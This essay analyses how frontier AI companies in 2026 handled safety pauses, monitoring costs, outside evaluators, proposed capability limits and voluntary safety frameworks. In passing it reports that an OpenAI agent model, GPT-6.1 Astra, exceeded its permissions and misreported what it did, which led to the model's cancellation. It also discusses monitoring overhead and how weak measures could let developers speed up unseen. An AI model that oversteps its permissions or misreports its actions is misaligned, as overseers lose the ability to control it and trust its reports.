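Monitoring may set OpenAI's research back more than the pauses did. If the company has a fixed amount of computing power for this work, 100 units that used to support 100 units of research now support only 83, because each unit of research needs another 0.2 for monitoring. Over a year, the company loses about a sixth of this work, or two months' worth. The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. Monitoring attracts much less attention than a pause, but it reduces the amount of research for as long as it continues.

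The calculation assumes that computing power is what limits the research. If the company is short of good ideas or skilled staff instead, it loses less. OpenAI also says the overhead varies a lot between tasks.

If all of Anthropic's growth had stopped for a month, its revenue would have been about 12 per cent lower. By the same calculation, a six-week stop would leave it about 16 per cent lower. Anthropic's six-week delay probably costs it much less than that, because it could still improve and sell its existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers or do other research.

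OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which reduced the cost of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The same decision would have been much harder for a company without a recent model on the market.

### Asking for common limits

Some developers have also asked for limits that would slow both themselves and their rivals. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in independent evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

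Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's argument and promised on 12 September to admit evaluators on the same terms, giving them access like an employee's. Elon Musk also endorsed the argument. Zuckerberg implied that companies didn't need to slow down together, and gave Meta's delay as an example of a company acting alone.

By November, OpenAI had scaled back its promise. It signed agreements with four outside organisations, which Mowshowitz welcomes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as useful but far short of what Altman had pledged. Apollo Research, for instance, gets a team of six inside the company for four months. It may publish its findings, and OpenAI can't remove one just for being unfavourable. But the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.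 Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access. He may have a grievance, but the published terms support his complaint.

OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the promises.

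On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, hours after Amodei proposed legislation. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage from their September pause as a reason for common standards. They left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

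A common limit needs a common measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually followed the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity.

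OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they test their models on different texts and split those texts into pieces in different ways. He also accepts that it doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much more capable. According to InfoCom's report, OpenAI calculated its published figures with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

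Narrow access for evaluators and a measure that nobody can check would make it easier for a developer to speed up in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this makes it harder for developers to hold back together.

### Profit, values or government pressure?

A company might slow down because caution is profitable in the long run, because its leaders care about the danger, or because it fears the government. These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions.

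| Explanation | When a company acts | How much it gives up | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | When an accident could cost it customers, lawsuits or a good price for its shares | Less than it expects to save | When caution costs more than it saves |
| Personal values | When its leaders learn of a danger, even if nobody else knows | Possibly more than it will ever earn back | When its leaders think the danger has passed |
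| Government pressure | After investigations, threats or new laws | Enough to satisfy officials | When officials lose interest |

OpenAI's pauses in August and September fit all three explanations. Each followed an incident, and by August AI developers were under increased scrutiny. OpenAI says it took its first steps immediately after the July incident, stopping some uses of its models a month before it published its account. Leaders who cared about the danger would do that, but so would leaders who cared only about money, because another break-in could have led to lawsuits or damaged OpenAI's own systems.

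The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was probably less of a sacrifice for safety than it appears, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. Hermle and the reader who replied to him agreed that a safe model is often the better product. The decision still shows that competition doesn't always make a leading developer release whatever it has.

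Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of personal values, if it was unrelated to any incident. The company's stock-market listing on 19 November might also explain the delay, since a firm about to sell shares has a reason to look responsible. But such a firm also has a reason to look fast-growing, and in its filing, Anthropic played down how much it would give up for safety. Still, its leaders may have feared a future accident, which would be a good commercial reason to wait.

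Government pressure best explains the White House Accord, which several rivals signed on the same day and which required little of them. It may also help explain why OpenAI's evaluators received less access than Altman had promised. Keeping the original pledge would have taken more staff time and reduced secrecy, and under the accord the company could say it had met its obligations without keeping that pledge. But OpenAI may also have had real security concerns about giving outsiders that much access.

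The weakened promises are harder to interpret. A company that cares only about profit would drop a pledge to pause once the pledge threatened its position. But leaders who sincerely believe their company is safer than its rivals might drop it too, because they think the world would be worse off if only the rivals stayed at the frontier. A developer's values therefore don't clearly predict whether it will keep such a promise, and a critic can fairly object that values explain little if they are compatible with both keeping and dropping it.

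The Financial Times column goes further and dismisses Amodei's stated concern as "just noise" next to the incentives. If that were right, developers facing the same incentives should behave the same way whoever led them. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower industry, while Zuckerberg saw no need for one, but the companies' incentives differ too. Meta can pay for its AI work out of advertising and was trying to catch up with the others.

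If a company took a slow or expensive precaution in secret, without an accident or official prompting it, that would be much better evidence of its values. Outsiders rarely hear about such precautions, or about safety work that companies skipped without being caught. The public record may therefore make developers look more or less careful than they are.

### Did the companies that paused lose business?

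OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It has a reason to emphasise that disadvantage, since it wants rules that would also bind its rivals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also says that the company's new safety requirements slow down releases. Neither statement includes figures for lost customers or revenue.

The available sales evidence doesn't suggest that pausing led to a large loss. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because OpenAI had released Astra, an impressive new model. OpenAI had slowed Astra down in August, so one of the companies that paused most visibly seems to have been taking customers from a rival at about the same time. But Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, so this doesn't compare a careful company with a careless one.

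The effect of a pause would be hard to see even if it were fairly large. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from around 140 per cent earlier in the year to 47 per cent in the third quarter. If a pause had reduced that quarter's revenue by 5 per cent, growth would otherwise have been about 55 per cent. That 8-point difference is less than a tenth of the actual fall, and new models, price changes or shortages of computing power could each have caused a swing of that size.

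Much of the harm to the developers may also come later, because customers in the autumn of 2026 were using models that had finished most of their training before the pauses began. Any effect of delayed pretraining will show up in models released in 2027, though a model might disappoint for other reasons.

The studies of other industries could compare dozens or thousands of firms, but there are only about five American frontier developers, and at least three of them delayed something in 2026. Several of the delays also came just after break-ins, so if customers had left, it would be hard to tell which of the two had driven them away.

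Even a few months of data can rule out the most extreme prediction, that a two-week pause is enough to leave a developer unable to compete, because OpenAI was still releasing leading models in September. But the pauses may have been short because OpenAI would have fallen too far behind during longer ones.

### Are safety frameworks easily discarded?

In 2024, Hermle wrote that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". He argued that no outsider can make a company keep its framework, so it lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. One reader thought this was far too strong, because a company that dropped its framework would risk looking hypocritical, and because large organisations find it easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them. The reader also suspected, without claiming any expertise, that the company might be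 sued for misleading customers or investors.

Hermle was right that companies *can* drop their promises. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in less than two and a half years, and gave competition as a reason. This is strong confirmation, because Hermle had called Anthropic seemingly the most safety-minded developer. If looking hypocritical hurt the company, it didn't stop investors from buying its shares nine months later at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

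The prediction that companies *will* discard their frameworks has been less accurate. Anthropic removed the most demanding promise from its policy but kept the policy and added outside reviews. OpenAI's framework became very inconvenient in August 2026, when OpenAI had a valuable model that might have crossed the Critical threshold. The company slowed down as the framework required and made its safeguards stricter, although it could have tried to argue that the model was only at the High level. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published a few weeks later, went beyond the existing framework and argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

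"Easily" is the hardest part to judge. The reader's point about habits and teams seems correct, since both companies kept revising their frameworks instead of abolishing them. But frequent revision can achieve the same result less visibly. A company that changes its policy five times in five months can rewrite a rule instead of breaking it, and outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to see what was removed.

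Voluntary safety frameworks have developed into regulation, as they have in some other industries. GovAI describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Californian law, which has applied since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It also makes it illegal to lie about compliance.

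But Hermle had warned that laws based on these frameworks would let companies set the terms, and California's law does let each developer decide most of what it promises. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in about that much revenue every twelve minutes during the first nine months of 2026.
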